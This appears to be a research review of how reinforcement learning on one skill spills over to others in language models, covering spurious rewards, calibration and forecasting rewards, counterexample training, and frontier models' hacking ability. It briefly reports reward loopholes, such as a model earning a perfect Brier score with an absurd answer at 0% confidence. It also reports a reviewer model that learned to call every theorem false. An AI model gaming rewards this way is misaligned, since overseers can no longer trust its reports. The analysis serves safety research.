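Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Even for Qwen, these rewards helped much less on a 2025 competition written after the models' training data ended. Weak and spurious rewards changed scores on it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

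Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code to reason, without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers. But if those accuracies had stayed the same, writing code in every answer would have raised the score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. At least 9.9 of the 21.4 points gained from the coin flip must therefore have come from something else.

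The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* explains that random rewards can favor a habit because of the cap on how far an update can change a token's probability. With a cap of 20%, a token at 90% can fall only to 72% before the cap applies, but it can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%. The cap therefore limits only decreases for that token, so random pushes up and down don't cancel, and they tend to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to do.

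Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame memorized test questions instead. They gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The Qwen model completed none of the problems on a newer benchmark. When they trained and tested the model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards improved it steadily, and it passed their estimate of the base model's ceiling. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of a similar but weaker effect in Qwen3-8B. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a third group of researchers argues that the cap's effect is too small to matter. They point to gains in some models outside the Qwen family and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. The review describes the question as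 open.

Whichever explanation is right, the result is a reason for caution about transfer studies, many of which train Qwen models and test on MATH-500. If random rewards can raise that score by 21 points, a similar rise after training on logic puzzles is weak evidence that learning logic improves mathematical skill. A run with random rewards would be a useful control, but few teams report one.

### The dispute in 2026

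The most detailed recent test, Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), compares 20 released models trained on mathematics with the reasoning models they started from. It splits each gain into three parts: finishing (answering before the token limit), reliability (being right more often when they finish) and reach (solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts, net of problems that only the base model solved). Finishing made up 82% of the change when the token limit was tight, while reliability made up most of the gain when the base model had enough room to finish. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

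Physics was almost absent from most of these models' reinforcement learning, so the physics scores also measure transfer. Averaged over the 20 models and measured at the token limit used in training, physics scores rose by about 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these cases were confirmed after further attempts or a reading of the solution. So the mathematics training did carry over to physics, but very little of the gain came from making new problems solvable.

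*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school problems. A small Qwen model got them right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. The paper does not rule out that longer training could add modest new reasoning ability.

The best evidence for new ability comes from other settings. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information over many steps, and the agent's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from 16. The comparison stops at 16 attempts, though, and many of the base models tested by Yue and colleagues caught up only after more attempts than that. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, whereas applying it after SFT mostly made the model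 more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define a model's capability boundary. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines it as the problems the model would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. This could include almost any problem with a short enough answer, since a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. A useful definition has to depend on how many attempts someone could realistically make.

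*Primitives and Paths* (2026) probably offers the best way to reconcile the findings, by focusing on what the base model can already do on a given task rather than on whether reinforcement learning creates ability in general. In its experiments on artificial tasks, rewarding correct final answers helped only when the model already reached some complete solutions; knowing all the component steps was not enough. After the model had seen examples of how to combine the steps, the same kind of reinforcement learning produced large gains. By this account, the small reach that Yang measured is typical of models already trained heavily on similar problems, and it needn't hold for tasks where the model has mastered the steps but seldom combines them.

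### Predictions for a safety-relevant skill

Suppose a developer trains a model to forecast. If shared update directions matter most, the spillover to AI research depends on how much the two tasks require the same changes to the model. Learning to weigh uncertain evidence might help it choose experiments, but learning how often incumbents win elections probably wouldn't. Small drift suggests that the training will do little harm to other skills, but dangerous skills could still improve.

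If reinforcement learning works by eliciting abilities a model already has, gains from forecasting practice should spread widely to other skills in a raw model. They should spread less in a heavily trained frontier model, which already has habits such as finishing its answers and checking its work. Elicitation would also limit gains in the trained skill itself. If a model almost never produces good conceptual reasoning, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward, and the developer will need good examples first.

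Better reliability may also help judgment more than it helps tasks that can be checked automatically. If a model writes a faster version of some training code in one attempt out of 20, a lab can run all 20 and keep the fastest. It can't pick the best of 20 forecasts this way until the event happens. An equal rise in the success rate of single attempts therefore helps forecasting more than this kind of coding. This supports a differential effect only partly, because AI research needs judgment too.

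### Choosing tasks by their gradients

In principle, a developer could use gradients to find training tasks with low spillover. They would compute gradients for each candidate task, for the safety-relevant skill and for a set of AI research problems, then keep the tasks whose gradients align with the skill's but not with the research problems'. They could also remove the component along the research gradient from every update. In the earlier example, where the wanted gradient is (3, 1) and the unwanted one is (2, 1), this leaves (0.2, −0.4). To a first approximation, the step no longer affects the unwanted task, but it lowers the loss on the wanted task by only 0.002 instead of 0.10. When two skills need nearly the same changes, removing the spillover also removes nearly all of the gain.

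Yang, Liu and colleagues chose domains for high transfer. Neither they nor the teams of Hu, Huan, Cheng and Yin tested choosing domains for low transfer. The curriculum results also give a reason to distrust using cosines to make that choice, because mathematics and code improved even though their cosines with the other domains were mostly negative. Anyone relying on those cosines to avoid improving mathematics or code would have judged the other domains safe to train on.

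Gradients might still help to shorten a long list of candidate tasks. To measure spillover, a developer would do better to train briefly on each remaining candidate and test the unwanted capability directly. This takes little compute on small models. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model for two passes through all 6,000 of Yang, Liu and colleagues' questions took about seven hours on four GPUs.

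## Experiments that train safety-relevant skills directly

The most direct way to measure spillover from a safety-relevant skill is to train a model on that skill and then test it on others. Few teams have done both. The best evidence comes from calibration, where a team can keep the tasks the same and change only the reward. In those experiments, most of the change in general ability seems to come from practice on the tasks, while most of the change in calibration seems to come from the reward. Research on forecasting has produced more training results but fewer tests of other skills. Training models to find errors has raised their mathematics scores, but the size of the gain is hard to determine.

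### Rewarding honest probabilities

Ordinary RLVR gives a lucky guess the same reward as an answer the model has good reason to trust, so the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, scores the stated probability instead. If a model gives an event probability *q*, and *a* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (*q* − *a*)², and lower is better:

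- The model says 80% and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The model says 80% and the event doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

If the event's true chance is *p*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model's answer, *q*, so the average penalty is lowest when *q* = *p*. For an event with an 80% chance, the average penalty is 0.16 for an answer of 80%, 0.20 for 100% and 0.25 for 50%.

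In forecasting, a developer can use the Brier score as a penalty with no further changes. But if the model also chooses the answer, it can cheat by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which earns a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Here *a* is 1 if the answer is correct. If the answer has chance *p* of being correct and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its real confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines correctness and the Brier score in the same way.

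GRPO can undermine this incentive because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and half of the model's attempts say 80% while the other half say 100%. Both forecasts are off by 10 points, so they should get equal credit on average. Without the division, they do. If the event happens, the 100% forecasts score 0.02 better than the group's mean, and if it doesn't, they score 0.18 worse, so their average advantage is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0. With the division, whichever forecasts score better get +1 and the others get −1, regardless of the size of the difference. The 100% forecasts then average 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and the model learns to be overconfident.

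Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

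### Calibration: little change in general ability

Damani and colleagues' experiment has a control that most transfer studies lack. They trained copies of the raw Qwen2.5-7B model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. One copy got the ordinary correctness reward, and another got the reward with the Brier term. They repeated this comparison with 15,000 mathematics problems.

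The table gives accuracy in percent and calibration error in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. "Elsewhere" is the average over six other datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
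|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1 | 39 | 47.8 | 45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9 | 26 | 52.5 | 49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7 | 10 | 50.9 | 25 |

Ordinary training worsened the models' calibration on other subjects, while the Brier term roughly halved the calibration error on those subjects. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reward. On HotpotQA, adding the Brier term cut calibration error by 34 points and raised accuracy on other subjects by 2.3 points, a spillover ratio of 0.07. On mathematics, it cut calibration error by 16 points and lowered accuracy on other subjects by 1.6 points, a ratio of −0.10. These ratios are very rough because calibration error and accuracy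 measure different things. But both are small and they have opposite signs, which is about what we would expect if the true effect were close to zero.

In the mathematics experiment, accuracy elsewhere rose by 3.1 points after calibration training and by 4.7 points after ordinary training on the same problems. This control suggests that the 3.1-point gain was not spillover from calibration training.

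A model that gets 62% of questions right can be well calibrated by reporting 62% confidence every time, even though this doesn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. To measure that distinction, Damani and colleagues also checked how often the model gave more confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. With the Brier term, this rose from 54% to 69% on HotpotQA and from 54% to 68% on other datasets. After training on mathematics, the gain on other datasets was smaller, from 53% to 60%.

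The reward reduced error much more than the instructions did. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9 points even when it skipped the analysis.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were correct, which gives calibrated confidence without affecting the ordinary model. The second model's calibration error was 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 elsewhere, not much worse than the single model trained with the Brier term. The drawback is having to train and run two large models.

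But accuracy on a single attempt may understate the benefit of calibration. When the model answered each question many times, weighting its answers by stated confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. An AI research agent could use the same ability to choose which of its ideas to test in expensive experiments. Better calibration could speed up dangerous work even if scores on all ordinary benchmarks didn't change.

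### Forecasting: better calibration elsewhere, but little evidence on other abilities

A developer can train a forecaster on past events if they happened after the model's training data ends. If the data ends in early 2024, a question about late 2024 is still a forecast for the model, though the developer already knows the answer. The forecasting company Mantic trained on about 10,000 such questions, as it describes in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. If the model can search the web, the developer also has to stop it from looking up what happened. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody yet knew during training.

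Training can improve forecasting. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with a Brier reward on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. With a modified version of the GRPO algorithm, the model's Brier score on 1,265 later questions improved from 0.215 to 0.192, and its calibration error fell from 8.9 to 5.4 points. Market prices scored 0.151, so the model was still much less accurate than human traders.

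Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. Its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% on one benchmark and from 51.3% to 57.9% on another. They then swapped which model gathered the evidence and which turned it into probabilities, and found that training had improved both steps. The improvement in gathering evidence probably spreads further, because finding good evidence is useful in almost any research, including research on AI, while a better sense of how often ceasefires hold is useful mostly for forecasting.

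Some forecasting gains are weaker than they look. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after training on 2,113 questions, beat several frontier models. Its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). Both models did worse than a forecaster who says 50% every time, which scores 0.250, and market prices scored 0.189. A gap of 0.002 on 265 questions is also far too small to rank the models.

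The training did change how the model worked. Its calibration error fell from 18.5 to 12.8 points, it submitted a forecast for nearly every question instead of 79% of them, and it made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues call this "evidence discipline". It could help in other kinds of research, but they don't test that in their main results.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, tested how training a model on forecasting affects its performance in other subjects. They trained Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

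Chandak and colleagues first tried Damani and colleagues' reward, but it offered little reward for guessing at hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right receives 0.1² = 0.01 on average, and the model replied "Unknown" about 40% of the time. They then added a second point for each correct answer, which raised the expected reward for that guess to 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. The share of "Unknown" replies fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

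The trained model was also better calibrated on SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a broad exam), none of which involve forecasting. An earlier version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports fewer made-up answers on SimpleQA. Chandak and colleagues emphasize transfer in calibration, not in knowledge or reasoning, which fits the results of Damani and colleagues.

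Even within forecasting, the gains depended on the question format. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 questions per run, training on open-ended questions raised the model's score on such questions from −0.009 to 0.086 (on a version of the Brier score where higher is better and 0 means no useful information). Training on yes-or-no questions raised that score only to 0.004, and training on open-ended questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. Since forecasting practice carried over so poorly between question formats, it seems unlikely to have a large effect on AI research, at least at this scale.

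The model's probabilities didn't become coherent in every way, either. Chandak and colleagues checked whether its forecasts of related events contradicted one another. Their detailed results show 15% and 4% fewer contradictions on two measures, though the main text gives 44% and 19%. But violations of one rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, rose by 46% on the first measure.

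The starting model mattered here too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning, gained 25 points in forecasting accuracy. Chandak and colleagues describe this gain as particularly large and attribute it partly to the model's poor initial performance. Spillover would probably be smaller in a frontier model than in this one.

### Error-finding: higher mathematics scores

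Reviewing a proof or a safety argument often requires finding a case where a general claim fails. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to do this for mathematics. They took true theorems and removed one condition from each. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample. A program can check that 2 meets the remaining condition (it is prime) and breaks the conclusion (it isn't odd).

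The team built 4,707 false claims, each with a checking program. A language model wrote the programs, and a human reviewer agreed with 97.7% of 177 sampled decisions. The team first trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on 1,000 examples, then with GRPO on about 3,500 more claims, using one of two rewards. The outcome-only reward gave 1 point for an example that broke the conclusion and nothing for a wrong example or for answering that none exists. The partial-credit reward also gave points for meeting the remaining conditions and deducted points for answering "none".

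The table gives percentages, averaged over four training runs except for the 35, which comes from one.

| Test | Before | After SFT | Partial credit | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding counterexamples | 30 | 35 | 49 | 46 |
| Recognizing true theorems | 27 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83 | 82 | 88 | 88 |
| MATH-500 | 13 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| College mathematics | 34 | 54 | 70 | 72 |

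With partial credit, the model gained 19 points at finding counterexamples and 52 on MATH-500, a spillover ratio of 2.7. On GSM8K it gained 5 points, a ratio of 0.26. Zouak and colleagues attribute part of the MATH-500 gain to answer format, because the untrained model often didn't follow the expected template. They regard GSM8K as the better measure of reasoning.

They are right to discount the MATH-500 result, and should probably discount it further. Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% on the same problems for the raw 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, higher than this model's score after all its training. The untrained model also ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict on 62% of the questions about true theorems, so much of the gain in mathematics may come from learning to finish answers within the token limit.

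The 5-point gain on GSM8K is more credible, but training on counterexamples may not have caused it. There was no control model trained on ordinary mathematics problems, and Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics scores. The tests beyond the target skill also covered only mathematics, which is very close to what the model practised, so they can't show whether the training helps with finding bugs in code or flaws in an argument written in ordinary language.

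The comparison between the two rewards is more useful. Both copies started from the same SFT model, trained on the same claims and ended with nearly equal mathematics scores, but the outcome-only copy was 33 points better at recognizing true theorems. With partial credit, a wrong example that ran without errors received at least 0.10, while answering "none" carried a penalty of 0.20, so the partial-credit copy learned to produce an example every time. The outcome-only copy answered "none" for 10% of false claims and about 66% of true theorems, so it had learned to tell them apart to some extent. As with the Brier term, changing the reward changed the model's judgment without much effect on general ability. However, the advantage appeared reliably only with the prompt used in training. When the team asked directly whether a theorem was true, the advantage shrank to 4 points and varied widely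 between runs.

The zero in the SFT column shows a risk of training a model to find errors. Every claim in the training data was false, and the SFT model learned to "refute" everything. When asked directly, it called 70% of true theorems false. A reviewer that objects to everything is of little use for checking an AI system's safety. The same thing happened with a second model, Gemma-3-4B, whose recognition of true theorems fell from 49% to 1% after SFT and recovered to 59% with the outcome-only reward.

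### Honesty, refusal and the safety tax

Researchers call a loss of general ability from safety training a safety tax, and some studies of refusal and safety reasoning have reported one. Such a loss also appeared in the calibration experiments when Damani and colleagues first trained their mathematics model with SFT on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied the same reinforcement learning. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, adding SFT reduced calibration error on other tasks from 25 to 18 points, but it also lowered accuracy on those tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the 47.8% measured before any training. The spillover ratio of the SFT step is about −1.

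Damani and colleagues suggest that the SFT made the model forget other skills, which would fit the damage SFT did in Huan and colleagues' experiments. A safety tax may therefore sometimes come from the training method rather than the safety behavior itself.

Other losses can appear when a model learns to abstain. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and on 200 of them the model is right only 30% of the time. If it learns to say "I don't know" to those 200, its accuracy falls by 6 percentage points, although it knows as much as before. A developer can choose how cautious the model should be. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c*, answering pays only when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or

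$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident, and with *c* = 3 when it is more than 75% confident. A tester should also make the model answer every question to see whether abstention training has reduced its ability.

Ordinary training, by contrast, can make models less honest. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions on which training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining. Zouak and colleagues cite work in which standard fine-tuning cut refusals to answer impossible mathematics problems by roughly 80%. A lab that trains heavily on mathematics and code may therefore need some honesty training just to keep its model as honest as it was before.

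Refusing dangerous requests is different from abstaining out of uncertainty, because a model can refuse a request it knows exactly how to carry out. If a model does worse on general benchmarks after refusal training, the cause could be the general caution that Desai and colleagues saw in models that refuse a lot. A tester would have to read the failed answers to find out. The forecasting, calibration and counterexample experiments didn't train refusal, so they provide no spillover ratio for it.

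None of these experiments trained conceptual or philosophical reasoning either. The closest work, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, did not use its judge to train another model's reasoning. The size and even the direction of spillover are therefore unknown for this skill, which Carlsmith considers very important to AI safety.

### What a decisive experiment would need

Damani and colleagues' design would be a good starting point. A team could take a model that has already had extensive post-training, so that it has little left to learn about answer formats, and train four copies of it with equal compute.

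| Copy | Tasks | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forecasting | Brier score | The training under study |
| B | Forecasting | 1 point for being on the right side of 50% | Measures practice at forecasting without the reward for calibration |
| C | Forecasting | Random | Measures changes that need no information about the outcome |
| D | Mathematics and code | Verifier | Measures what ordinary training would do with the same compute |

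Suppose the score on AI research tasks rises by 2 points in copy A, which practiced forecasting, and by 6 points in copy D, which received the ordinary training a lab might otherwise have run. Forecasting practice has some spillover to AI research, but it leaves the score 4 points lower than ordinary training would. Without copy D, researchers could measure only the spillover.

Two runs with the same number of training steps could use very different amounts of compute, because Afifi and colleagues' agent reads about 36,000 tokens and writes about 2,200 for each forecast, while a mathematics problem may be only a few lines long. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing training on a Brier-type reward with a separate calibrator, using the same data, model and compute. The separate calibrator would be a valuable fifth condition because it doesn't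 change the main model's abilities.

The tests should cover dangerous skills as well as general ones. Damani and colleagues tested question answering and mathematics, and Zouak and colleagues tested only mathematics besides their target skill. A model could get better at choosing AI experiments or finding security flaws without changing its benchmark average, so the team would need to measure these skills separately. The team should also let the model make several attempts and use its own confidence to choose among them, because calibration may help most in that setting. Each test should use more than one answer template.

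The effects may be only one or two percentage points, so the tests also have to be large. On a 500-question test where a model gets half the answers right, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/500) = 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.2 points if the errors are independent. Reducing that to 1 point would take 5,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if the team compares the models question by question. The team would also need several runs of each kind, because Hu and colleagues got noticeably different results from two runs with apparently the same settings.

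This experiment is feasible with a small model. Chandak and colleagues' final run took about 1,000 hours on H100 GPUs, so three runs of each of the four copies would take about 12,000 hours, less than the 20,000 they estimate for their whole project. But an 8-billion-parameter model can do very little AI research, whatever skill it is trained on. Measuring spillover to AI research would require a model close to the frontier, and few organizations outside the leading labs can run the experiment at that scale.

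## What frontier systems show about spillover

Each new frontier model is an uncontrolled experiment on spillover, because the developer changes the training and outsiders can see which abilities rose. The results are easiest to follow in computer security, where developers and government institutes regularly test for hacking ability. Security skills also have the dual use that makes spillover a concern, since finding a software flaw is the first step to both fixing and exploiting it.

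### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could secure their software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills. It attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which it says also made the model better at patching flaws.

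The two abilities didn't arrive together, though. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues compared the two models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, using a five-level scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause. They also had both try to turn flaws in an older version of Firefox into working exploits.

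| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at the two mildest levels | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Full control of the program (level 5) | 0 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

Mild crashes slightly more than doubled, while working exploits rose about ninetyfold. Any lead that fixing had over exploiting seems to have mostly disappeared after one model generation.

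Anthropic's statement about training doesn't rule out some direct practice. Any large collection of real programming tasks will include some security bugs, and a model that learns to fix them practises part of the skill, even if nobody chose the tasks for that purpose. The "general improvements" could also come from a stronger pretrained model, in which case reinforcement learning would explain only part of the gain.

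Even if the models' security skill is entirely spillover, it did not have to spread far. Security work consists largely of reading and writing code, and a program can often check the result, so this is closer to the transfer from mathematics to code in small models than to transfer from code to forecasting. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were real. Mythos Preview also did well at rating how serious a flaw is, which takes more judgment. Human experts gave exactly the same rating in 89% of 198 reports. But severity ratings follow fairly settled conventions, which most questions of judgment lack.

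Outside tests support the claim that the model was unusually capable, but they don't show where the skill came from. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of security benchmarks. If so, two labs reached similar skill separately, which could be because security ability follows from general ability or because both had security work in their training data. Some of the skill is now clearly trained on purpose. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that OpenAI released in November 2026 and trained specifically to find and validate exploitable flaws.

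### Why security scores can jump

Security scores sometimes rise far more than coding scores. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), AISI tested models on a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in, after their developer had switched off the security safeguards. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

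The same two models score close to each other on most coding tests. In the scores the coding company Cognition lists in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra leads by 1.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 1.4 on DeepSWE and 5.8 on FrontierCode. Its only large lead is on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, where it scores 57.9% and the other model scores 37.3%.

One likely reason is that small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. If a model has to get 20 steps right and succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes the task in 0.8²⁰ = 1.2% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes 0.95²⁰ = 36%, so a gain of 15 points per step makes success about 30 times as likely. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide, but results on long tasks have followed a similar pattern. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security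 Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on one suite of long security tasks at the end of 2025, and the best closed models began solving some of them within a few months.

A small general gain from spillover, one that would be treated as noise in many transfer experiments, could push a dangerous capability over a threshold. But a large jump in a security score doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned much about security.

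### Removing the hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese lab Moonshot has published something close to a direct test of spillover. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of its earlier model Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The announcement on the Kimi blog describes joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

The model became better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training grew. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot attributed the rise to security-related text in the mid-training data (material the model reads between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks unless Moonshot included them for defensive work.

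Because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security material from both stages of its training but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the model with a version trained with the security material, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
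|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

With the material, the score rose by 57.2 points over K3. Without it, the score rose by 47.7. The share of the rise that remained is therefore

$$\frac{81.0 - 33.3}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{47.7}{57.2} \approx 0.83$$

The 83% figure probably slightly overstates the effect of the remaining training, because scores near 100% have little room to differ. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. According to Maier, a task also counted as solved if any of three attempts worked. If all tasks were equally hard, the attempts were independent, and K3 was tested in the same way, the chance of success on a single attempt would be about 13% for K3, 43% for the released model and 54% for the version without cuts. By that measure, 72%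 of the rise still remained.

This doesn't show 83% spillover from coding, because K3.1 Pro is a stronger model overall and its extra training covered far more than code. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so it must have known a good deal about security, and training that made it a more persistent agent could have brought out more of that knowledge. Some security material may also have slipped past the filter. Moonshot reported these figures from a single test of its own. It cut both mid-training text and reinforcement learning tasks, so the 9.5-point difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

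Moonshot compared general training alone with general and security training together, but it didn't test security training alone. If K3 had received only the security material and reached 75%, the same calculation would attribute 73% of the rise to security material and 83% to everything else. The shares would add up to more than 100% because each kind of training would teach much of what the other does. The 83% shows how little removing the security material achieved, which is what Moonshot needed to know, but it doesn't show how much of the rise each kind of training caused.

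A spillover ratio from coding to hacking is even less certain, because it depends on the coding test. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro 61.2%. Coding therefore rose 5.25 points while hacking rose 47.7, a ratio of about 9. On Terminal-Bench 4, a harder test, Cognition measured K3 at 21.5%, and Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro. That 44.2-point rise gives a ratio of about 1.1. The two companies may have run the test differently, although their figures for GPT-6 Astra are nearly identical (57.9% and 58.2%). Since scores on the harder coding test and the hacking test rose by similar amounts, the ratio of 9 is probably due more to the easier benchmark than to hacking.

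### Skills that have lagged behind

The Decoder reported that K3 came close to leading American models such as GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but lagged in mathematics and security. The security result came from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in which K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. These gaps could mean that general ability failed to spread, but one possible explanation The Decoder offers is distillation. Moonshot may have trained K3 on the outputs of stronger models, and K3 could have picked up their performance on common tasks without their skill at rarer ones.

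K3's weak security results may simply reflect weaker coding on hard tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3 was half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol, at 88.3%, but on the harder Terminal-Bench 4 it was almost 16 points behind.

The gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones is harder to dismiss. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They argue that models have improved quickly where success is easy to verify, and that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks of that kind. In their own project, frontier agents did open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

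METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar split in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's well-known measure of AI progress, which rates tasks by how long they take a human, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes press coverage of the results.

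Both of those tasks are close to skills that people want to train first. Evaluating a philosophical argument is a form of conceptual reasoning, and designing evaluations is everyday work in AI safety. Models are still weak at both, even though labs have trained them heavily on mathematics and code. That fits the small-model experiments, in which mathematics training did little to improve open-ended answers.

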